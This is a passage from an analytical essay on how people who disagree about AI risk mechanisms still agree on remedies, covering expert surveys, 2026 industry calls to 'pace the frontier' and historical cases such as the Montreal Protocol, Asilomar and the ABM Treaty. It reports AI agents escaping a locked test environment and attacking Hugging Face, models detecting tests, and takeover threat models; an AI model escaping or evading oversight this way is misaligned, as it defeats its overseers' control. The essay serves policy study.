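A worried expert can reply that this variety matters less than it seems. An amateur who plays a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it. In the same way, people may disagree about how AI would defeat them but agree that humans can't reliably control systems more capable than themselves. The concerned participants in the institute's study reasoned along similar lines when they brought up the large mammals.

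AI Impacts draws a similar distinction in its overview of the arguments for existential risk. It lists specific scenarios, such as destructive competition between AI systems, separately from general evidence that doesn't point to any particular scenario. However, the general evidence includes the opinion of machine learning researchers in its own survey. If those researchers are worried because of particular scenarios, counting their opinion as separate evidence counts the scenarios twice.

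The interviews offer a rough test of the reply. Six of the 32 pessimistic mechanisms are clearly about AI systems that outmatch people or escape their control:

- the misaligned superintelligence (14 chains)
- self-improving AI (10)
- a gap in intelligence that makes control impossible (6)
- minds too alien to understand (5)
- a hostile uprising (4)
- networks of AI systems with goals nobody designed (2)

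Together they account for 41 of the 115 chains in the pessimistic catalogue, just over a third. The shared core is therefore much larger than the 14 chains suggest, but most of what the pessimists said falls outside it.

Clarke and colleagues found something similar. Their median respondent gave a combined 50% probability to the three scenarios in which powerful, misaligned AI systems take over the future. The researchers surveyed had thought more about misaligned AI than almost anyone else, yet they typically left the other half to war, misuse and everything else.

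Some mechanisms outside the core don't need AI to be more capable than people. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should also include AI systems well below human level, including those that existed at the time. Better control can make some dangers worse. A dictator who uses AI to watch and subdue a population wants systems that do exactly as he says, so solving the control problem would help him. The gradual loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require any system to disobey either.

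The core covers more chains if it is described more loosely, as capabilities growing faster than people's ability to manage them. Adding the three mechanisms that fit this description (technology in general outgrowing people, safety work falling behind, and the scaling-up of unsafe systems) brings the total to 65 of the 115 chains, a majority. But the looser version no longer explains why AI in particular is dangerous. The people who described technology outgrowing human wisdom were also talking about biotechnology and nanotechnology.

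## Agreement on remedies among people who disagree about causes

Some of the best-known opponents in the debate support the same measures despite having incompatible accounts of the danger, and in 2026 the heads of several rival AI companies all said they wanted to slow down. Such overlap would be rare if agreement declined steadily from possibility to remedy.

### Two opposed forecasts, one list of measures

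In April 2025 two groups published widely read and nearly opposite accounts of where AI is going. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates rapidly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, predicts gradual change, more like the spread of electricity or the internet.

Later that year the two of them joined three of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Several of the group had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

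They disagree about what comes afterwards. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon, and think people will outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. All of them agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the result wouldn't be normal at all.

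They also agreed on several measures, which they described as sensible whichever forecast is right.

| Measure | Broad or specific | How the two sides differ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits, published safety reports, protection for whistleblowers | Broad | They give a joint reason: openness helps under many worldviews |
| Government experts who can track and test AI | Broad | No difference stated |
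| No AI control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons | Broad | The *AI 2027* authors might lift the ban once someone has rigorously shown a system to be safe; Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a human job |
| Research on aligning AI, and on controls that work without alignment | Specific to misaligned AI | The *AI 2027* authors expect other controls to fail against superhuman systems; Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in them |
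| Watching for a secret intelligence explosion | Specific | The *AI 2027* authors expect an explosion; Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to prevent one |

The authors did not make the division into broad and specific themselves. All of them also want AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders against cyberattacks can use it too.

Watching for a secret intelligence explosion is the most surprising item, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect one. But they have conceded that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and they accept that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous if it happened. The remedy they accept is also fairly modest. Companies would tell the public about their latest capabilities, safety incidents and test results, which would be useful even if AI research never sped up.

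Most of the measures would fail the test for a complete remedy. The paper proposes that auditors examine the most advanced systems during and after training, but it doesn't specify what should happen when a system fails. It also doesn't propose a licence, a cap on capabilities or a pause.

Outside the joint article, the two sides still disagree about policy. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side objects to the claim that control without alignment is enough, and to setting some risks aside as speculative or not immediate. Both sides can support research on control and alignment, but they would split a fixed budget very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a "middle ground" between the two positions is hard to find.

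Other attempts to find common ground are more general. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity needs an ecosystem in which people living alongside AI keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture stable enough to let them build it. Few people would object to either goal, but people who accept both could still disagree about which laws and treaties to adopt.

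### Surveys of remedies without prices

Surveys of experts show broad support for similar measures. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett of GovAI and his colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with every statement. Of these respondents, 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, have outsiders audit it, restrict unsafe uses and hire people to attack it in search of flaws.

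In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues came closer to testing whether a remedy is broad. They asked 76 experts about 27 measures, covering four areas of risk (weapons such as pathogens, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, and discrimination). In every area, more than 60% of experts agreed that three measures would work: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. An expert on elections and an expert on pathogens can therefore want the same audit for unrelated reasons, as the supporters of the broad remedy did in the invented panel of nine.

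Neither survey specified what the measures would cost. Respondents could agree with all 50 of Schuett's statements without giving anything up, and a measure can work well but cost too much. Uuk and colleagues did ask experts to choose a preferred combination of measures, and each of the three leading measures appeared in more than 40% of the combinations chosen. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their Delphi panel which measures work, so its results can't fill this gap.

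Support for a remedy probably falls as its drawbacks grow, as one would expect. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the speed of AI development, where slowing down has obvious drawbacks, they split almost evenly between wanting it faster, slower or unchanged. The surveys' samples and questions differ too much for a proper comparison.

When a remedy is broad, it matters less which mechanism people fear, but it still matters how much risk they see. Suppose a measure removes a tenth of whatever risk AI poses. The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, whose median estimate ended at 20%, would expect it to cut the risk by two percentage points. The sceptics, whose median ended at 0.12%, would expect a cut of about a hundredth of a point. If both groups cared equally about avoiding the catastrophe, the concerned group would be willing to pay about 167 times as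 much for the measure.

Both groups would still accept a measure that costs almost nothing, or one whose other benefits justify its cost. An audit might do so by catching a medical chatbot that gives patients the wrong dose. The two groups can disagree about more expensive measures without either being inconsistent. Joint lists of remedies are therefore likely to contain mostly cheap measures, even if everyone who signs them is sincere.

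### A letter that asked the government to act

The events of 2026 tested whether people in the AI industry would agree on something expensive. The employees' letter of July, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed, and Zvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

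The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* compares the tools they requested to brakes, and says the signatories "don't actually agree with each other". They did agree on an action, but the US government would be the one to take it, so an employee or a company could support it without giving up much.

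Even then, "pacing" had more than one purpose. The signatories worried that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose company's agents had just escaped from a locked testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told a podcast that it might be necessary to pace development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Slower release might be enough for someone who wants time to strengthen hospitals and banks, but gaining time to understand AI systems requires slower development.

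The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies themselves to act in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September. They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's three steps

Eight days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of AI systems might do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

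Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He argued that present models are worth studying and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger. His case for slowing down therefore depends on research being useful now, and people who signed the 2023 letter could agree with him while thinking he should have supported a pause three years earlier.

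He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

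Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and unconditionally. The other two steps needed other people. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but he gave no figure for how much slower progress should be.

An earlier proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, was more precise about what would trigger a slowdown. It suggested that companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that a company whose model fails pause certain research and development and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. The proposal specified who would act, what they would do and when, and an outsider could in principle see whether a company had complied.

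### "Dario is right"

Altman replied that he agreed development needed to be paced, and that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds leading models, wrote "Dario is right". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Musk soon described a different kind of slowdown. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public.

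This difference matters because delaying a release helps if the danger is a criminal who subscribes to the model, but it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which escaped during an internal test. Musk had agreed with Amodei's words but rejected, at least as a forecast, the slower development Amodei was asking for.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, but he also pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported that month. Judging by their statements alone, Musk supported pacing and Zuckerberg opposed it, but the practices they described were similar, since both had in mind a company deciding for itself when to release a product.

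Even people who could agree that AI companies should slow down, such as Karpf and Amodei, also disagreed about who should be in charge of slowing them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition can make the risks worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

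Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents that month, a much smaller commitment than slowing down.

### What the companies did

Of the three steps, the companies made the most progress on evaluators. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Anthropic planned to give them desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable" to those of its own risk assessment teams. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the evaluators had started work. He added that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary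 agreement Trump and six technology companies signed in September, had advocated similar steps across the industry.

People with quite different fears about AI, and people who simply distrust the companies, can all support embedding evaluators in those companies. An evaluator who can watch a model being trained might notice signs of deception, weak safeguards against bioweapons, or poor protection against theft. Evaluators can also check whether a company that claims to have slowed down really has.

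Agreement on evaluators became less complete when the companies had to put it into practice. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls the original commitments excellent but argues that the companies, to protect their trade secrets, have not given evaluators the full access they promised. Zvi also doubts Amodei's proposal to make companies publish risk assessments, because he can't see how to write the requirement so that a reluctant company couldn't game it.

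The companies also made larger sacrifices, but each acted alone. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

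Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving over a hundred more. Smaller research projects continue. The company will delay pretraining again if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards in January.

Outsiders find it hard to tell how much this slowed Anthropic down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. In October, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its stock market listing documents. Meanwhile, it kept releasing new models. The author still believes there was some delay, since a false statement to investors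 carries legal risk.

In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. Amodei could still have been sincere, since he had written in September that progress would "still seem fast", and a company can move more slowly than it otherwise would have but faster than last year. But outsiders can't check a commitment that fits any observed speed, and inside evaluators could check it only if they knew what the company would otherwise have done.

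### Two November proposals

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Both companies now wanted developers to demonstrate better safeguards before their models passed certain levels of capability, but their reasons and proposals differed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the danger comes from | Careless choices in how developers train, test and safeguard AI | AI so far beyond people's understanding that they lose control, even if it shares their values |
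| Main remedy | A law requiring tests, audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successor | Limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which rise as safeguards and human abilities improve |
| Who would decide | Public authorities, with the power to block training or release | The companies, through shared standards |
| Taken alone so far | Six-week delay; trial of a 14-day wait | September pause; promise to publish a measure of its models' progress |

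If Altman and Brockman are right about the danger, an audit showing that a model is aligned wouldn't be enough to justify making it much smarter. If Amodei is right that the size of the risk depends mostly on how carefully people build AI, limiting models' intelligence could delay cures for diseases and add little safety. For now the companies can avoid deciding whether to make aligned models much smarter, because neither thinks present safeguards are good enough for much more capable systems. They would have to decide if alignment research succeeded.

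OpenAI proposes to base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay below a limit while its models became more capable. OpenAI hasn't said what the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

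Anthropic's proposal is more definite. The company now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

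Suppose a company finishes a new leading model every four months and needs each one to build the next. Adding 14 days to the cycle would slow progress by about 10%, 60 days by a third, and 90 days by 43%. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited. A company could take the voluntary wait alone and fall only slightly behind, but with a longer one it could still lose its lead unless its rivals had to wait too.

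### Is the agreement more than a word?

On an optimistic reading, the joint article and the evaluators are what Sunstein had in mind. People who disagree about how AI would cause harm, or whether it will, have found particular measures they can support for their own reasons. The evaluators are a particular measure, so they fit his idea better than "pacing", which is an incompletely specified agreement like the Red Lines call.

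On a pessimistic reading, the agreement lasts only until a remedy requires a sacrifice. Nothing in the joint article would seriously slow a company down, Musk's version of pacing would not restrict research, and no company has yet made a binding agreement with its rivals to progress more slowly.

The pessimistic reading is right about joint commitments, but it can't easily explain why OpenAI paused training or Anthropic delayed it. Companies that cared only about appearances would hardly have done something so expensive. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This suggests another obstacle: two companies might each be willing to slow down if the other did, but fail to agree because neither can check. Evaluators could help with that, so an agreement that requires little of companies may make a more demanding one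 possible later.

The companies also agree more about the mechanism than the forecasters do. Amodei, Altman and the employees who signed the July letter all expect AI to speed up AI research, and differ mostly over what would follow. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the speed-up would lead to superintelligence. The joint article is therefore the better example of agreement without a shared theory, and its measures also cost less.

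A waiting period might appeal to both sides, because the burden on companies depends on how much new models speed up AI research, which is what the two sides dispute. If the models add little, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests, a company loses little by keeping them out of that research for 90 days. If they speed it up enormously, the company loses a great deal, but people also need the time much more. The sceptics might still object to the cost of enforcing the rule, or to giving officials the power to extend it.

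## How far agreement without a shared causal account has carried policy before

The AI companies began talking about pacing too recently for anyone to know whether a remedy lasts when its supporters disagree about the danger, but the outcomes of older disputes are known. Governments have protected the ozone layer, set rules for genetic engineering and limited missile defences, each time on the advice of scientists who couldn't be sure they were right. Stix and Maas cite the genetic engineering and missile cases to support cooperation among people with different theories, but the scientists involved often shared more of a theory than this argument suggests.

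### What experts have to share, according to Haas

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued that governments coordinate on problems they don't understand by turning, often after a shock or crisis, to what he calls an epistemic community. This is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members have four things in common, which correspond only roughly to the four levels of agreement.

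| What members share | What it gives them | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Values | A reason to act | Priority, loosely |
| Causal beliefs | An account of what leads to the problem, and of how policies would change the outcome | Mechanism |
| Tests of validity | A way to decide which claims count as knowledge | None |
| A policy aim | Common practices directed at a set of problems | Remedy, loosely |

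Haas's list doesn't include possibility, but anyone who accepts a causal account of a harm also accepts that the harm can happen. The tests of validity on his list don't match any of the levels, but they resemble the agreement to judge open models by their marginal risk.

In Haas's theory, members of an epistemic community share both values and causal beliefs. People who share values without causal beliefs form an interest group or a social movement, while a profession, such as economists, shares causal beliefs without the values. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermine their causal beliefs, but expects an interest group to carry on.

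Officials also care about causes because they want to know what will happen if they ban a chemical and what will happen if they don't, which they can't work out from shared values. Haas writes that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter more than technical merit does.

Haas set out to explain the experts' influence, and he says that they don't necessarily produce truth. In a footnote he warns that shared understandings can have serious unintended consequences, citing a study of the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War.

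### Ozone: a cause that nobody had proved

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nonflammable, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the stability that makes CFCs safe to handle also lets them drift up intact into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from that light. According to an account quoted in Pielke's *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, Molina and Rowland worked out what would follow by combining other people's measurements with known chemistry, without doing experiments or making new observations.

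American shoppers acted before any government did. Richard Benedick, later the chief US negotiator on ozone, recalls that press coverage between 1976 and 1978 led millions of them to give up CFC sprays, and the US market for the sprays collapsed.

Governments signed the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. It covered research, cooperation and monitoring, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people were disappointed that it contained no controls. That May, *Nature* published the report of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* presents the convention as a result of that discovery, but the dates given by the journalist Sharmila Kuthunur show that the signing came first. At Vienna, governments agreed to study a danger inferred largely from calculations. People with very different estimates of the danger could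 agree to that, much as the two advisers in the earlier example could both want a test.

The Antarctic ozone hole alarmed the public and embarrassed the modellers, because the loss was much larger than existing models could explain. Formal talks began in December 1986, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, on 16 September 1987. Benedick describes the science during the talks as speculative. The forecasts changed each time scientists refined the models, and scientists had not detected the thinning that theory predicted over the middle latitudes or any of the predicted harm. Proof that CFCs were involved in the hole came in March 1988, six months after the signing.

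Governments limited CFCs without proof, but they had an unusually definite causal account that identified the chemicals and the reaction. The remedy was specific, yet an official who doubted Molina and Rowland could still vote for it as insurance in case they were right. Benedick thinks it helped that the consequences were clear to the negotiators even while the science was uncertain, since the damage would be "global and fatal" within decades.

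Benedick also calls scientific consensus a crucial element, while Pielke rejects the familiar story that a consensus beyond question drove ozone policy. They disagree less than it seems, because Benedick defines consensus as "an accepted common body of data and analysis", and people can accept the same measurements, including the gaps in them, before they accept the same conclusion. This is close to Haas's shared tests of validity. This distinction also explains why the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, which opposed controls, funded the Antarctic research that was finding ozone losses after the British government stopped paying for it in 1985. The association's members wanted the question settled one way or the other so that they could plan.

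Economic advice mattered as well as chemistry. The National Security Archive's documents show that President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers helped to sway his cabinet. Economists could presumably favour the treaty after weighing its costs and benefits, whatever they thought of the models.

The drafters of the Montreal Protocol expected to revise it. Panels of experts regularly reassess the science, technology and economics, and governments adjust the controls in response. Governments moved quickly after the 1988 proof that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer, and the list of controlled substances eventually grew from eight to more than 90.

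### Asilomar: rules for a hazard nobody could estimate

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different organisms. An international group of scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They disagreed about the size of the risk, but they could still reach a decision because few if any thought the method was free of risk, though this meant they agreed on little more than the possibility of harm.

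Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) acknowledged in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that researchers had little idea whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Researchers knew nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal or plant DNA could infect higher organisms. The scientists still agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

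| Level of containment | Intended for experiments that | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | have hazards that people can assess and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | create new kinds of organism that, on the evidence, are not appreciably more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | could produce an agent with significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, microbes that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
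| High | could cause severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested microbes |

The scientists put off a few experiments altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

Berg and colleagues needed some causal reasoning to assign experiments to containment levels. DNA from warm-blooded animals seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so experiments with unidentified pieces of it went into moderate containment. DNA from cold-blooded animals went into low containment, unless the organism made something known to be dangerous. Berg and colleagues admitted that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive".

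The scheme could work despite this ignorance because nearly every harm the biologists feared began with an organism escaping the laboratory and surviving. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 100 a year. One biologist thinks an escaped organism would cause an epidemic one time in ten, and another thinks one time in 10,000, so they put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. If sealed rooms and weakened bacteria make escape and survival a thousand times less likely, both estimates fall a thousandfold. The two can agree that containment cuts the risk by that factor while still disagreeing about what an escaped organism would do.

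Berg and colleagues had no way to tell whether the rules were too strict or too lax, so they wanted stricter standards at the start. They described the risk levels as interim, to be raised or lowered with experience, and asked for annual workshops and for research on how well the organisms survive. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* reports that the guidelines became the model for those of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The institutes relaxed their rules in steps over the following years, as the feared harms did not appear. The entry calls the meeting's wider lessons controversial.

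### Missile defence: a full theory and no data

By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1960s had a detailed theory of how nuclear war might start, but no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers to test it on. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that leaders in this situation formed their expectations from theories and models.

According to the theory, peace lasts while each side can retaliate after a surprise attack. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might strike first and survive the retaliation. Its adversary, knowing this, would build more missiles or be tempted to fire early in a crisis. Defending cities would therefore make war more likely. Most senior American officers found this reasoning odd. A rival school of strategists thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war, and wanted defences to help it do so.

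The theory's supporters, who included presidential science advisers, argued their case in Congress and in print. Herman Kahn complained, in a book that supported missile defence, that about nine in ten of the scientists who usually spoke in public on such matters were against it. Some supporters also took the argument to Soviet colleagues. In early 1964 two Americans presented a paper on it at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of international meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons. A joint Soviet-American group on disarmament met for ten years from 1965. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each.

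Adler's thesis is that American ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. But Soviet officials had plenty of other reasons to sign, and he lists them in a note:

- They thought that the Americans were well ahead in the technology.
- They realised that missiles carrying several warheads were changing the balance.
- They wanted to make parity with the United States official, and to improve their position in whatever the agreements didn't restrict.
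- They wanted to project power and to strengthen détente.
- They hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy.

A government that expected to lose a race in missile defence would want to ban the race even if it thought defences were a good idea. In the early 1960s, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, noted that Soviet military planners seemed uninterested in the technical approach to arms control. Other observers saw some change after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet leaders may have come to believe the theory by 1972, and Adler makes a reasonable case that they did, but their signature can't prove it, just as signing an open letter doesn't prove what the signatory fears.

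The treaty is thus an incompletely theorized agreement between two governments, one of which had based its position partly on a theory. The American experts were also less united than Haas's definition might suggest. Adler describes them as several factions with enough common ground to oppose their rivals, and some scientists who wanted complete disarmament supported arms control only as a temporary measure. They could support the same policy despite different final goals because they agreed about what missile defences would do.

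The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to defend itself against missiles from smaller states. Stix and Maas's worry about brittle agreements applies here, although the treaty failed only after thirty years and the end of the Soviet Union.

### When the mechanism can wait

The Vienna Convention and the Asilomar rules were the remedies that needed the least agreement about causes. The Vienna Convention called on governments only to find out more. The Asilomar rules dealt with a step in the causal chain that came before all the disputed ones, and the people making the rules could block it themselves.

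Missile defence shows how dangerous it can be to make policy without a shared causal account. Someone who thinks of nuclear war as missiles landing on cities will want to shoot them down, while someone who accepts the theory of deterrence will think that building defences brings war closer. Both can agree that nuclear war is possible and that preventing it is the top priority, yet each will see the other's remedy as part of the danger. A mistake about the cause was therefore riskier here than with CFCs, where it would have wasted money, because it could have helped to start a war.

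AI policy has disputes of both kinds. People who fear terrorists see letting anyone download a powerful model as reckless, while people who fear that a few companies or governments will control everyone else see it as a safeguard. Agreeing that AI is dangerous won't settle that dispute. The case for requiring incident reports, however, doesn't depend on which group is right. A counterpart to the laboratory door is harder to find. Sealing a model off from outside networks might help against an AI system that tries to escape, but it would do nothing about the gradual loss of power, which happens through ordinary, permitted use. The only step common to all the feared routes is building and using more capable AI, which helps explain why people with unrelated fears can sign a call to pause and why companies find a pause so expensive.

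Revision also worked best where people had something to measure. Governments used ozone readings to decide when to tighten the Montreal Protocol, and the National Institutes of Health used experience with modified bacteria to decide when to relax its rules. Washington and Moscow had no comparable way to detect small errors in their theory of deterrence, so their main choices were to keep the treaty or leave it.

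### What AI doesn't share with these cases

CFC makers could develop chlorine-free substitutes, and Benedick considers private investment in them crucial. AI companies have no comparable substitute, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. The ozone negotiators also agreed on what would happen if the ozone layer were depleted, whereas AI experts dispute the outcome as well as the cause.

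The Asilomar scientists were regulating a technique that had no practical application in 1975, so few people stood to lose money. They could also weaken a bacterium, test whether it survived outside the lab, and largely trust the result. By contrast, some AI models can tell when they are being tested, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way out of their test environment.

The ABM Treaty involved two governments and large installations that are hard to hide, while a dozen companies can train models in buildings that look much alike. Deterrence may also be partly self-fulfilling. Adler quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who told Congress in 1969 that the "somewhat self confirming expectations of non-use" were growing stronger every year. Leaders who believe that a nuclear war would be suicidal are less likely to start one, but a misaligned AI system won't behave any better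 because people expect it to be dangerous. AI does have one advantage, which is that researchers can run experiments on the systems that worry them, as strategists could not with a nuclear war.

### Choosing cases that suit the argument

All three stories end in an agreement, which is why people retell them, so they can't show how often experts agreed and nothing came of it. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, points out that most research on epistemic communities has concentrated on groups of scientists and on single cases. A researcher who studies one case has usually heard of it because something happened. In Haas's own collection, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who planned the economic settlement after the Second World War and found that expert agreement was possible only on matters removed from day-to-day politics. That is a warning for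 AI, which is hardly removed from politics.

Even the chosen cases are easy to distort. The Centre for Public Impact's account places the discovery of the ozone hole before the Vienna Convention, which makes the convention look like a response to that evidence. The convention came first, and in it governments agreed to look for evidence.

The plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946 could support the opposite lesson, that governments can agree on what makes something dangerous and still not agree on a policy. The United States would have put all its atomic weapons production under an international authority, and other countries would have given up the right to make such weapons and placed their facilities under the authority's control. Nobody disputed how the weapons caused harm, since they had already destroyed two cities, and the proposal specified who would do what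 in more detail than most AI declarations do. The Soviet Union still rejected it, and the arms race went ahead.
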